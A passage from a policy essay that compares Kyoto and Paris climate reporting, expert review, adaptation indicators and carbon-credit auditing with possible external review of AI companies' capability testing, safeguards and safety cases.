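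Pulles's results are good evidence that later rounds of review did not change the totals much. They are weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because his data begin with the 2007 submissions, several years after reviews started, and there was no similar group of unreviewed countries for comparison. His figures also could not show deterrence, since an inventory that was honest from the start needs no correction. Stable totals do not prove accuracy either, because reviewers checked whether governments had followed the agreed methods but did not measure emissions independently. Some countries' land-use figures switched between net emissions and net removals from one submission to the next, and reviewers accepted them.

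### Treating untested AI models as dangerous

For AI companies, an adjustment could mean that a model counts as above a capability threshold unless its developer can show that it is below. Suppose a developer has no adequate test of whether its model helps novices make biological weapons. An outside evaluator would list the missing evidence and give the company six weeks to supply it. If the company still couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it would have to apply the safeguards that its own safety framework requires above it.

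This would remove an advantage of weak testing, because a company would have to pay for either good tests or the safeguards. Kyoto reviewers could also adjust a figure when a government had used a poor method or explained its method too vaguely. An AI rule would need to cover poor or vaguely explained tests too, since a developer could otherwise satisfy it with an easy benchmark.

The coal mine example points to a loophole. A developer that used OpenAI's thresholds and feared its model was "Critical" might accept a presumption of "High", the lower level, to avoid the test. The evaluator should therefore presume the highest level that the evidence can't rule out, even though this would sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model. To make this less common, evaluators could accept strong results from a more capable model of the same type, or exempt models far too small to pose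 the risk.

Setting the margin would be harder than it was for emissions. The Kyoto factors came mostly from published uncertainty ranges, and nobody has comparable ranges for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators would have to rely more on judgment, so companies would need a way to appeal, as Slovakia did.

The Kyoto timetable would also be too slow for AI. Steps 4 and 5 alone could take 43 weeks, long enough for a company to release a model and replace it. The presumption should instead apply from the start until the company supplies the evidence, ideally before release.

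The Greek case suggests reviewing the organization as well as the model. A developer could lose its testing team or change contractors, as Greece did. An evaluator could ask who now runs the tests, whether they can repeat the old ones, and where the records are.

The hardest part to copy is the trading ban, because AI companies have no emissions market to lose. A substitute would have to be valuable to the company, controlled by someone else and easy to restore once the company had fixed the problem. Several benefits might qualify:

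- **Government contracts:** agencies could stop buying a model until its evidence was complete. This would matter little to a company with few public customers.
- **Computing power:** a government could withhold subsidized computing or, where it controls chip exports, licences. The largest developers need subsidies least, and a cut-off could do far more damage than a missing test justifies.
- **Legal protection:** legislators could give companies in good standing some protection from lawsuits, and suspend it for those that fail to report. This would reach companies without public contracts, but it requires a law and could leave victims with less compensation.

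Legal protection looks the most promising, because a company that left the scheme would lose it. Canada could escape its penalty by leaving the Kyoto Protocol, because the penalty applied only to members. A voluntary AI scheme could partly prevent this by requiring companies to agree in advance that evaluators will finish reviewing any model released during their membership. Without a contract or law to enforce that agreement, though, a company could still break it.

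## The Paris Agreement's first round of reports and expert reviews

Governments left the Kyoto Protocol's sanctions out of the Paris Agreement, but they extended reporting and review to nearly every country. Experts now check whether a government has reported properly and how it is progressing toward its pledge. They are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is good enough, and nobody can punish a government that ignores their advice.

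### What a government reports

Governments agreed on the detailed rules in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), also known as decision 18/CMA.1. Every transparency report must contain an emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress on the country's pledge. Developed countries must also report the money and other help they give to developing countries. Developing countries "should" report the help they need and receive, and all countries "should" report on climate impacts and adaptation.

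Reviewers can make a "recommendation" only when a government falls short of a "shall" rule. For weaker rules, such as those worded with "should", they offer an "encouragement". A government can ignore either without penalty, though the review report remains public.

Each government picks one or more indicators to track its pledge, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of economic output or hectares of new forest. Indicators do not have to be numerical. The government reports the starting and latest values and compares them. Once it has data for the final year of the pledge, it assesses for itself whether it met the target, and the reviewers then consider that assessment.

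### How a review works

The rules allow four review formats:

| Format | How it works | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| In-country | The team visits the country, with its consent | For the first report and at least two in ten years, including the one that covers the pledge's final year |
| Centralized | The team meets in one place and may review several countries | For reports that do not get a visit |
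| Desk | Experts work remotely from their own countries | At most once every five years, and not for the report on the final year |
| Simplified | The climate secretariat checks the inventory for completeness and consistency | In years when only an inventory is due |

Governments and some intergovernmental organizations nominate experts to a roster, and the secretariat chooses a team from it. Experts must complete a training course before they review. The team must have expertise in every significant part of the inventory, in climate policy and, where relevant, in finance. One of the two lead reviewers comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. As under Kyoto, experts serve as individuals and the same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

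The secretariat and the government agree on a review week at least 14 weeks ahead. The review team should send its first questions four weeks before the review week, and the government should answer within two weeks. At the end of the review week, the team gives the government its draft recommendations. The team then has two months to write a draft report, the government has one month to comment, and the team has another month to finish. The whole process takes about seven and a half months, and the rules set a limit of 12 months.

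The secretariat publishes the final report. A government can ask reviewers to keep particular information confidential if it gives a reason, and the reviewers must keep that information confidential even after the review ends.

### What reviewers may not judge

The rules forbid reviewers to assess whether a country's pledge, domestic policies or support for other countries are adequate, or whether its chosen indicator is appropriate. Reviewers may tell a government that it forgot to report a base-year value, for example, but not that its target is too easy.

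Progress can be hard to sum up because many countries have several targets and are on track for only some of them. In UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025), the lead reviewers advised review teams to assess each indicator separately. If a country reaches its target early, the team should say so but leave the final assessment until the end of the pledge period, because emissions might rise again.

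These limits probably made it easier for governments to accept foreign reviewers. But they also allow a country with an easy target to get a better review than one that narrowly misses a demanding target.

### Flexibility for developing countries

Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet some requirements can use looser versions of them:

| Requirement | Standard rule | Flexible rule |
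|---|---|---|
| Gases in the inventory | Seven | Three, plus any others in the pledge or in earlier reports |
| Newest year of data | At most two years before submission | At most three years before |
| Years covered | Every year since 1990 | The pledge's reference year and every year from 2020 |
| Key categories | Sources making up 95% of emissions | Sources making up at least 85% |
| Comments on the draft review | Within one month | Within three months |

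Each government decides whether it needs this flexibility. It must name the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers check that it has supplied this information, but they must not question whether it lacks the capacity. If a country using the flexible rule submits data that are four years old, reviewers recommend newer data, but if the data are three years old, they cannot even encourage the country to meet the standard rule.

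According to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), 47 of the 66 developing countries it covered used at least one of the 12 flexible rules. The reasons they gave were mainly technical problems, such as a lack of national data, and weak coordination between government agencies.

### Peer questioning and the Article 15 committee

Governments can also question one another about their reports and reviews. They submit written questions through an online platform that opens three months before a session of the UN climate talks. The country under discussion should reply at least a month before the session, but it can skip late questions and object that a question is out of scope. The secretariat publishes the exchange. At the session, the country gives a presentation and takes more questions. Anyone can watch online, but only governments may ask questions.

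If a government doesn't report at all, the matter can go to a committee set up under Article 15 of the agreement. The committee has 12 members with scientific, technical, economic or legal expertise, according to Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*. Before the committee meets, the secretariat tells it which governments have submitted their mandatory reports.

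The committee can take up a missing report on its own initiative. It can then talk to the government, help it find support, recommend an action plan or publish a finding of fact, but it cannot impose penalties. If a government has submitted a report with serious and persistent faults, the committee needs that government's consent to consider those faults. In September 2025, the lead reviewers were still discussing how to define such faults.

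### The first round in numbers

By the deadline of 31 December 2024, 88 governments had submitted their first transparency reports, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The total reached 110 by the end of September 2025 and 140 by 17 November 2026. By then experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 countries had taken part in peer questioning.

The November figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate summit. Governments never adopted it, and UN climate chief Simon Stiell confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that they could not reach consensus. The draft's count is still the most recent available.

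A review counts as "completed" when its review week ends, but publishing the report can take much longer. By the end of September 2025, experts had completed 40 reviews, but the secretariat had published only 11 reports. Developing countries had submitted 91 transparency reports by 31 May 2026, and the secretariat had published only 17 reviews of them, according to UNFCCC (2026).

About 55 members of the agreement had not reported by November 2026. Reporting rates in September 2025 ranged from 97% in the group of Western European and other mostly rich countries to 45% in Asia-Pacific and 38% in Africa. But most of the missing reports were probably not overdue, because the more than 70 least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Only 27 of them had done so by 5 June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13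 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so it does not have to submit the second report. Other members' reports are due by 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

The reviews take a lot of expert time. By September 2025 the secretariat had put together 44 teams with 335 places, an average of between seven and eight per team. If each expert worked five days in the review week, the teams would spend about 1,700 working days on that week, not counting preparation or report writing. A growing number of experts from developed countries declined to take part because they lacked funding or had other work. The lead reviewers asked governments to pay for their experts' participation and release them from other duties throughout the review, not only during the review week.

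### What the reviews found

Many of the problems were in the systems countries use to produce their reports. According to the UNFCCC's newsletter, common needs included better data collection, uncertainty analysis, quality control and emissions projections. Some countries also needed better ways to track their pledges.

The lead reviewers' guidance addressed the recurring question of what to do when a government used a basic Tier 1 method for a key category, which normally calls for national data. If the government had documented that it lacked the resources for a better method, reviewers should only encourage improvement. If it had given no explanation, they should recommend that it either use a suitable method or document its reasons. Some governments also listed climate policies without estimating how much those policies had cut emissions or were expected to cut them. Reviewers should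 then look for an explanation and, if it was missing, recommend that the government provide one.

PATPA's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), a presentation on how the reviews work in practice, notes that they uncover many small inconsistencies. Countries spend a lot of time answering questions, and some can't follow every recommendation because they lack the data or money. The presenter suggested that countries add the recommendations they can't follow to a long-term improvement plan.

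Staffing was a deeper problem. More than 20 countries reported depending on a few trained people, and more than 20 relied heavily on international consultants. These countries risk losing expertise when a person or contractor leaves, much as Greece did before its Kyoto suspension. Many also complained of delays in getting money from the Global Environment Facility, which helps pay for developing countries' reports.

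The reports did allow an early look at progress. In the 2025 synthesis, the secretariat could assess progress for only 79 countries. It found that 50 of them, which produce 58.6% of global emissions, had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. This was a modest finding, since the data ended in 2022 and some of those 50 could still miss their targets.

### Does review change what governments do?

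*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 paper from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start. It takes the number and variety of reporting governments as a sign that countries take their duties seriously, and it found the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that peer questioning attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than the designers of the process had hoped.

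Several governments that went through a review also told the secretariat that it had helped them find gaps and improve their methods. The secretariat organizes the reviews and chose which comments to publish, so their comments are weak evidence of how governments in general felt, but they fit the Maryland findings.

Van Deursen and Gupta doubt that disclosure makes governments more accountable, and better inventories and a high reporting rate do not resolve that doubt. The lack of interest in the peer questioning sessions strengthens it, because governments are supposed to use them to put pressure on one another. The sessions began only in 2025, however, so it is too early to conclude that they cannot work. C2ES's *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement* includes options for raising their political profile.

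The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a simplified version of the process in a laboratory game, described in *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016). Players set a target for their group, pledged individual contributions to a common fund and then decided how much to pay. In some groups, they also reviewed one another. Review raised pledges more than it raised contributions.

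A laboratory game leaves out much of what might make review work in real life, such as elections, campaigners and officials who want to fix a faulty inventory. The result still suggests caution, because if review mainly makes people promise more, then more ambitious pledges are poor evidence that it is working.

### A two-year cycle for AI models released weeks apart

The Paris reporting schedule would be far too slow for AI companies. A model released on 1 January 2027, the day after a report was due, would first appear in the report due on 31 December 2028. The review could take until the end of 2029, three years after the release. If the company could also use data that were two years old, as governments can, the delay could reach five years. A developer that released a model every eight weeks would release 13 models between reports.

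Even the simplified review can take 14 weeks. The secretariat has six weeks to send a draft, the government has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat has another four to publish the result. An AI company could easily release another model in that time.

A company should therefore report when it has a new model to release or use, rather than on fixed dates. Before each release, and before employees start using a powerful new model internally, the company could submit a short standard form listing its tests, results and safeguards. An outside evaluator could check within days that the form was complete and matched the company's safety framework. This check would catch skipped tests but might miss badly designed ones.

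A slower review once or twice a year could examine the testing team, its methods and records, and the security of model weights. Reviewers should visit the company, as Paris reviewers visit a country, because much of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish. The Paris confidentiality rule would also work well here, as long as companies had to explain what kind of information they were withholding.

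The reporting rules for AI would also need more frequent updates. Governments adopted the Paris rules in 2018, and C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) notes that their first official review is due by 2028. Since AI tests go out of date much faster than emissions methods, evaluators should be able to change the list of required tests without renegotiating the whole system.

Published recommendations would be one of the easiest parts of the Paris review process to copy. Evaluators could list each unmet requirement, say whether the company's own framework made it mandatory, and record whether the company had fixed it by the next review. Readers could then tell a new mistake from one the company had still ignored after three reviews.

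The flexibility rule would be riskier. A start-up may not be able to afford every test that a large developer runs, but a company shouldn't be able to excuse itself from tests by making a claim that evaluators can't question. Relief could depend on revenue or computing budget instead, and it should never cover a test that is essential for a particularly dangerous model.

AI companies know enough to ask one another good questions, but they may hold back to avoid the same scrutiny in return. For AI, peer questioning should therefore also be open to evaluators, researchers and journalists, perhaps with an editor to remove duplicate questions. The company could refuse to answer a question, but the refusal would be public.

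### Finding reviewers without ties to rivals

Paris reviewers come from a roster of experts nominated by governments. If AI companies nominated reviewers in the same way, a team could easily include a direct competitor's employees. Those employees might exaggerate a rival's faults, learn its trade secrets or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment later. Independent specialists can have these problems too, since many have worked for a developer, receive funding from one or might want a job at one.

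With teams of the average Paris size, reviewing nine leading developers twice a year would take about 140 expert places. The small pool of experts would be a bigger obstacle than the number of places, because the same people would have to serve repeatedly and a specialist in biological risk can't replace one in cybersecurity.

Some Paris rules would help, especially training, rotation and the requirement that experts act as individuals, but they would not be enough. Reviewers should also disclose their jobs, investments and funding, stay out of reviews where they have a direct interest, and wait some time before joining a company they have reviewed. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose and pay the reviewers. The funding has to be secure, because qualified people turned down climate review work when nobody would pay for it.

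### What a ban on judging adequacy would cost

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only if its model can plan and carry out a biological attack without human help. Many dangerous models would fall below that threshold. Under Paris-style rules, reviewers could confirm that the company had run its tests, reported them correctly and kept its promise, but couldn't say the threshold was too high. The company could then advertise a clean review, and dropping a promise might make its next review look even better.

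The ban on judging indicators would do the most damage in an AI scheme. An emissions target usually has an obvious indicator, but an AI developer can choose between an easy benchmark and a serious attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Reviewers who couldn't criticize that choice could say little about whether the result was accurate. The scheme should drop this part of the ban, even if companies object.

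Companies may be more willing to share sensitive evidence with reviewers who only check facts than with reviewers who also judge how much risk society should accept. This is a better argument for not having reviewers assess the threshold itself. A separate body could do that, much as Britain's Climate Change Committee comments on matters that Paris reviewers may not address. It would need access to the reviewers' findings, and the review's first page should state that the team did not assess whether the company's promises were strong enough.

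## Climate commitments that cannot be expressed as a number

A government can promise to close its coal plants, rewrite its building code or prepare its cities for floods without promising to cut emissions by a specific amount. The Paris rules include a way to track such promises, though governments still disagree about how to apply it to adaptation, the adjustments people make to live with a changing climate. Most promises in AI safety frameworks are also of this kind.

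### Policies without an emissions figure

The indicator for a pledge need not be a number, but it must be relevant to the pledge. The government must define any terms readers need to understand the indicator. It also fills in a table called the structured summary with the starting point (such as a baseline or base year), any values from earlier years and the latest value.

Some indicators need only a yes or no. In 2021 the British government promised to stop generating electricity from coal by October 2024, unless the plants captured their carbon. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, so anyone could see that the government had kept its promise. An indicator for a promise to adopt a new building code might need a few defined stages, such as drafted, adopted and in force.

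Other pledges have a number that isn't an emissions figure. China's 2030 pledge includes a promise to raise its wind and solar capacity above 1,200 gigawatts (GW). With official Chinese figures, a summary of progress by the end of 2023 would look like this:

| Part of the summary | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | More than 1,200 GW by 2030 |
| Indicator | Installed wind and solar capacity |
| Starting point | About 535 GW at the end of 2020 |
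| Latest value | About 1,050 GW at the end of 2023 |
| Progress | 515 of the 665 GW needed, or 77% |

China passed its wind and solar capacity target in July 2024, more than five years early. But its CO2 emissions kept growing under every version of the government's carbon intensity figures. Emissions would probably have grown more without the new wind and solar plants, but the capacity figure can't show how much more. It also doesn't measure how much electricity the plants produced or how many coal plants China built alongside them.

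### Why adaptation reporting is optional

Adaptation includes building sea walls, planting crops that survive drought and warning people about storms. The Paris Agreement set a global goal of improving countries' ability to adapt, strengthening their resilience and reducing their vulnerability. CGIAR, an agricultural research network, notes that governments have long struggled to measure progress on adaptation, compare results between countries and link the evidence to funding.

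Governments may describe their adaptation work in their transparency reports, but they don't have to. *Transparency is what states make of it* (Van Deursen and Gupta, 2024) traces how this compromise came about, using government submissions, records of negotiations and 12 interviews.

Before the Paris summit, the European Union and the United States wanted national pledges to focus on cutting emissions. Many developing countries wanted the pledges to include adaptation, but without more paperwork. They hoped to report mainly on the help they needed, because this might bring in money. Developed countries feared that standardized reports of those needs would leave them less room to negotiate a future finance goal. They preferred reports on actions already taken, ideally in a separate system.

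Governments also disagreed about whether to measure adaptation in a common way. India wanted common metrics, Ethiopia was uneasy about a common method, and Canada, New Zealand and Australia argued that adaptation couldn't be measured. Developing countries got adaptation into the pledges and the transparency system, but reporting on it was voluntary and the agreement required no common metrics.

The argument about expert review went differently because this time developing countries wanted more scrutiny. The least developed countries asked for reviews of adaptation information, which could have helped them improve their reports and draw attention to their problems. Governments ruled this out in 2018. When developing countries raised the request again in 2022, a senior negotiator from a developed country told van Deursen and Gupta that richer countries worried such reviews would distract reviewers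 from emissions.

Later that year, governments agreed that a country could volunteer its adaptation chapter for review. Small island states had wanted the option of a specialist review of only loss and damage, the harm that climate change causes despite efforts to adapt. They had to accept a review of the whole chapter, but could ask for particular attention to certain parts. The reviewers' training courses came out in September 2023 without the one on adaptation, which was unfinished.

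### From thousands of candidates to 59 indicators

In 2023, governments agreed on eleven targets under the global adaptation goal. Seven cover subjects such as water, food and health, and the other four cover assessing risks, planning, carrying out plans and learning from the results. Over the next two years, experts reduced thousands of possible indicators to a list of 100.

At the COP30 climate summit in Belém in November 2025, governments adopted 59 indicators based on that list. The decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), gives nine indicators to water and only two to infrastructure and settlements. It also limits how anyone may use them:

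- Governments use them voluntarily.
- Nobody should use them to compare countries.
- Funders may not make them a condition for giving money to developing countries.
- They do not create standard methods, benchmarks or a compliance system.

These limits dealt with some of the fears that had shaped the Paris compromise, but they make the results much harder to interpret. For example, one indicator is the share of health facilities that are "resilient to climate-related hazards". One government might count any hospital with a flood plan, while another might count only those whose power and water would keep working in a flood. Both could report 80%, so readers would learn little from comparing the two figures.

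Many governments were unhappy with the list or with how the summit adopted it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) reports that Panama, Uruguay and several others protested that the chair had ignored their attempts to speak and declared the decision adopted. They also complained that the final list erased two years of technical work. The summit's president, André Corrêa do Lago, said he regretted that nobody had told him about their requests, but the decision stood. C2ES's *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026) reports that some governments questioned the decision's validity and several recorded formal reservations.

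According to CGIAR, developing countries also worried about missing data and weak methods. IDDRI, a French policy institute, concluded that the list fell short of the original ambition but should still give countries a useful common basis for sharing experience.

### The dispute over who improves the indicators

The Belém decision left much of the technical work for later. Governments gave themselves until November 2027 to improve the definitions and methods, with help from a technical task force, and invited countries to test the indicators in the meantime. IIED's *From aspiration to application* (2026) advised governments to start with a small subset of the indicators and find out which data were missing. The OECD paper *Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation* looks at how countries could use their second transparency reports for early tests.

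Countries disagreed about the task force almost at once. At talks in Bonn in June 2026, developing countries wanted governments to take part in its work or oversee it, while developed countries wanted governments only to review the results. Mustaqeem's *Global Goal on Adaptation* (2026) reports that many developing countries blamed the earlier expert-led process for producing indicators they found unsatisfactory. The talks also stalled over adaptation funding and ended without agreement. Mustaqeem wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' positions, and mostly blames those countries for the outcome. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) also reports that negotiators failed to agree on adaptation funding.

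Before the COP31 summit in November, Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026) warned that without a task force, a full count of how the world is adapting could be delayed until 2033. A draft from 19 November, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), proposed a task force that would write a factsheet for each of the 59 indicators and state whether a usable method existed. The draft still had three options for choosing the task force's members, and in two of them governments would nominate all the experts. In the third, governments would nominate fewer, and the chairs of the talks could add up to 11 recommended by UN bodies and other organizations. The experts would serve as individuals under all three options.

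Governments adopted a decision on the adaptation goal at the end of the summit, even though the broader "Antalya pact" collapsed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, call the decisions that passed weak. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that many developing countries criticized the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation funding.

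### What each kind of indicator misses

The 59 indicators mix two types. A process indicator shows whether someone took a promised step, such as writing a plan. An outcome indicator shows whether the intended result followed, such as fewer deaths from floods. The table pairs examples of each from the Belém list, in shortened form:

| Subject | Process indicator | What it can miss | Outcome indicator | What it can miss |
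|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | People covered by early warnings | Whether warnings arrive in time | Deaths and missing persons per 100,000 people | Whether the weather was unusually mild |
| Health | Health workers trained in adaptation | Whether they use the training | Deaths linked to climate, compared with an estimate of deaths otherwise | Errors in the estimate |
| Farming | Land farmed with adaptation methods | Whether the methods suit the land | Crop yields | The effect of fertilizer, prices or rain |

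The floods around Valencia in October 2024 show how a country can do well on a process indicator while people remain in danger. Spain had a system that could send alerts to every mobile phone in an area. The national weather service issued its highest warning on the morning of the floods, but the regional government didn't send the phone alert until after 8 p.m., when water had already trapped many people. More than 220 people died. The region could have scored close to 100% on an indicator that counts people covered by warnings.

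A similar problem affects adaptation plans. According to a UNFCCC draft, 96 countries had submitted national plans by 18 November 2026. This count is useful because a government without a plan may be less likely to prepare well, but a consultant can write a plan that no ministry ever funds. The Belém list therefore also includes how far governments have carried out their plans. This is better, but a government that planned very little could still report carrying out all of it.

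Outcome indicators avoid this problem, but the results they measure depend on much more than policy. Deaths may fall for five years because no major storm arrives, then rise in the sixth even though the country is better prepared. Nineteen of the 59 indicators refer to results "as an outcome of adaptation actions". This wording covers only the effect of adaptation, but the decision gives no method for separating that effect from luck, economic growth or unrelated policies.

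So it makes sense to use both types, and to investigate when one improves and the other doesn't. If warnings cover more people but storms of similar strength kill no fewer people than before, officials should check whether the warnings arrive on time and whether people have somewhere safe to go.

### Turning "adequate safeguards" into checkable parts

Suppose an AI company promises to release a model only with "safeguards adequate to the risk". An outside evaluator can't check this as written, because the company could call almost any safeguard adequate. Asking for a single number wouldn't help much, since nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

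The company could instead divide the promise into parts, as in the table below. The example is a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Question | Checkable version of the promise | What the evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk? | The company names the threat, the model version and who will have access | The written decision |
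| Who decides? | A named executive decides after written advice from the head of safety | Signatures and the advice itself |
| By what date? | At least 14 days before release, and again before any major change to the safeguards | Dates of the decision, release and changes |
| On what evidence? | Outside testers attack the final version of the model and its safeguards | Test logs, methods and version numbers |
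| Who disagreed? | Anyone on the review team can attach an objection, and the executive must answer it | Objections, replies and private interviews with staff |
| What would reopen the decision? | A serious weakness that the company has not fixed within seven days | Incident records |

This would help the evaluator detect failures such as an executive signing the decision after the release, or testers attacking an older version with stricter safeguards. Requiring the company to answer objections would also stop it from leaving them out of the final document. A blank space for objections would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone agreed or that people were afraid to disagree. Private interviews would help the evaluator tell which, especially if they included people who had recently left the team.

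However, nearly everything in the table is a process indicator. A company could complete each step, record three strong objections, answer them badly and release a dangerous model anyway. The evaluator would still have to report that the company had followed the process.

The company should therefore also report results, such as how often attackers got past its safeguards. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous biological instructions and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would still happen about 5% of the time:

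0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the test is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't show that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attackers also learn from their failures, and they may know methods that the testers didn't try. But getting one answer from a model is far from making a weapon, so the 63% is not the chance of an attack. The company would need other evidence to relate the 63% to that chance.

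The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. Biological attacks are rare, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from a year without one about whether a particular safeguard worked. Near misses, such as a user getting past the safeguards before the company closed the account, could be more useful, but like other incident counts they would depend partly on how hard the company looked.

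### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators had to explain to the regulator what could go wrong on their own installation and why their precautions were good enough.

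A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the biology example, the main claim might be that releasing the model through the company's own website would not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. The supporting claims could be:

1. The company has identified the main ways in which the model could help an attacker.
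2. The safeguards block that help, even when skilled people try to get around them.
3. Thieves are very unlikely to get the model's weights.
4. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards, the company will notice and fix it before much harm is likely.

The company would then attach evidence to each claim and state its assumptions. For example, the second claim might rest on the 300 failed attacks and the assumption that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers. Reviewers could challenge either, and could also ask whether the four claims, if true, establish the main one. With only a list of indicators, a company can report good scores on ten tests without explaining why those scores show that the risk is acceptable.

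This makes safety cases a better fit for a promise like "adequate safeguards", but they are slower to review and harder to compare than indicators. Two companies may divide the same risk in different ways, and a reviewer needs considerable expertise to notice a missing claim. Indicators are better for showing whether a company's performance changed from one release to the next.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had been badly done and had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe anyway. They aimed to document its safety more than to find out whether it was safe. An AI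 company that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake.

One way to reduce this risk is to pay some reviewers specifically to look for reasons the argument might be wrong, and to publish their strongest objections with the safety case. Indicators can also help. If the fourth claim depends on fixing new weaknesses within seven days, the company should track how long fixes take and reopen the safety case when one takes longer. Otherwise an argument that was sound at release could stay on file long after one of its assumptions had failed.

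Even a careful safety case leaves some questions to judgment. Reviewers must judge whether the testers were similar enough to real attackers and whether the company overlooked a way the model could cause harm. They can explain their reasons and say how confident they are, but another competent team might reach a different conclusion. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. More evidence can inform that choice, but the people exposed to the risk may reasonably disagree with the company that profits from the release.

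## Carbon credit auditors paid by the projects they audit

The simplest way to pay for the review of a safety case is for the company under review to hire the reviewers. The Kyoto Protocol used this arrangement for its carbon credits, with projects choosing and paying the private auditors who checked whether they had really cut emissions. The auditors approved hundreds of millions of credits that probably represented no real cut.

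### How a project earned credits

The Kyoto Protocol had two carbon credit schemes for projects. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) covered projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation (JI) covered projects in countries with emissions targets. A project earned one credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent it kept out of the air. The buyer of the credit could then emit one tonne more.

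A CDM project went through three steps:

1. **Validation:** an auditor checked the plan, including the baseline (the emissions expected without the project) and "additionality", meaning that the project needed the money from credits to go ahead.
2. **Verification:** once the project was running, an auditor checked its monitoring data and certified the cut, which was the baseline minus actual emissions.
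3. **Issue:** the CDM Executive Board, a UN body, issued the credits. The board also accredited the auditors and could suspend them.

Suppose a wind farm replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and earns 100,000 credits a year for it. If the owner would have built it anyway, the credits represent no additional cut in emissions, and any extra emissions that buyers offset with them raise the global total. Nobody can measure what would have happened without the credits, so the auditor has to judge whether the owner's account is believable.

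Joint Implementation (JI) also required the host country to cancel one unit of its own emissions allowance for every credit it issued. This protected against worthless credits only if the country needed its units, and Russia, Ukraine and several other countries had far more than they needed. Most host countries also approved projects under their own rules. Only 3% of JI credits went through the alternative track, in which an international committee reviewed the projects.

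### Suspensions of the largest auditors

The CDM board did punish auditors. After a spot check in November 2008, it suspended the Norwegian firm DNV for five breaches of its requirements, according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects. SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009) reports that the firm's accreditation was restored by February 2009. In September 2009 the board suspended SGS, which had verified almost half of the scheme's registered emission cuts, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009).

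The CDM Executive Board then suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD in March 2010. The board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* states that the firm had given some projects a positive opinion despite having concerns about their additionality. The board doubted that the firm could resist undue pressure. It also objected that the firm's staff could qualify in a technical field after three months' experience.

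TÜV SÜD could keep working under existing contracts but could not submit new projects or requests for credits. It had six months to fix the problems or lose its accreditation. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* expected little effect on credit prices, because the UN's backlog was so large that credits from other auditors would replace TÜV SÜD's.

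The board's advisers had already considered a more basic reform, in which the board would hire the auditors. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) accepted that this would remove the temptation to please clients, but listed six objections:

- Auditors couldn't plan their staffing, and the board might hire a firm that was too busy.
- The board might not know about a firm's conflicts of interest.
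- It was unclear who would be liable for an auditor's mistakes.
- Firms might dispute how the board shared out the work.
- The system would take a lot of organizing.
- Someone would have to decide how to pay the auditors.

The panel recommended keeping the old system, but proposed that auditors should not check any client to which they or a related company had sold other services. Its objections were mostly administrative, and none was a reason to trust auditors paid by the projects.

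### Factories that made more waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto rules, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so a factory that burned a tonne could earn 11,700 credits. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while CDM credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

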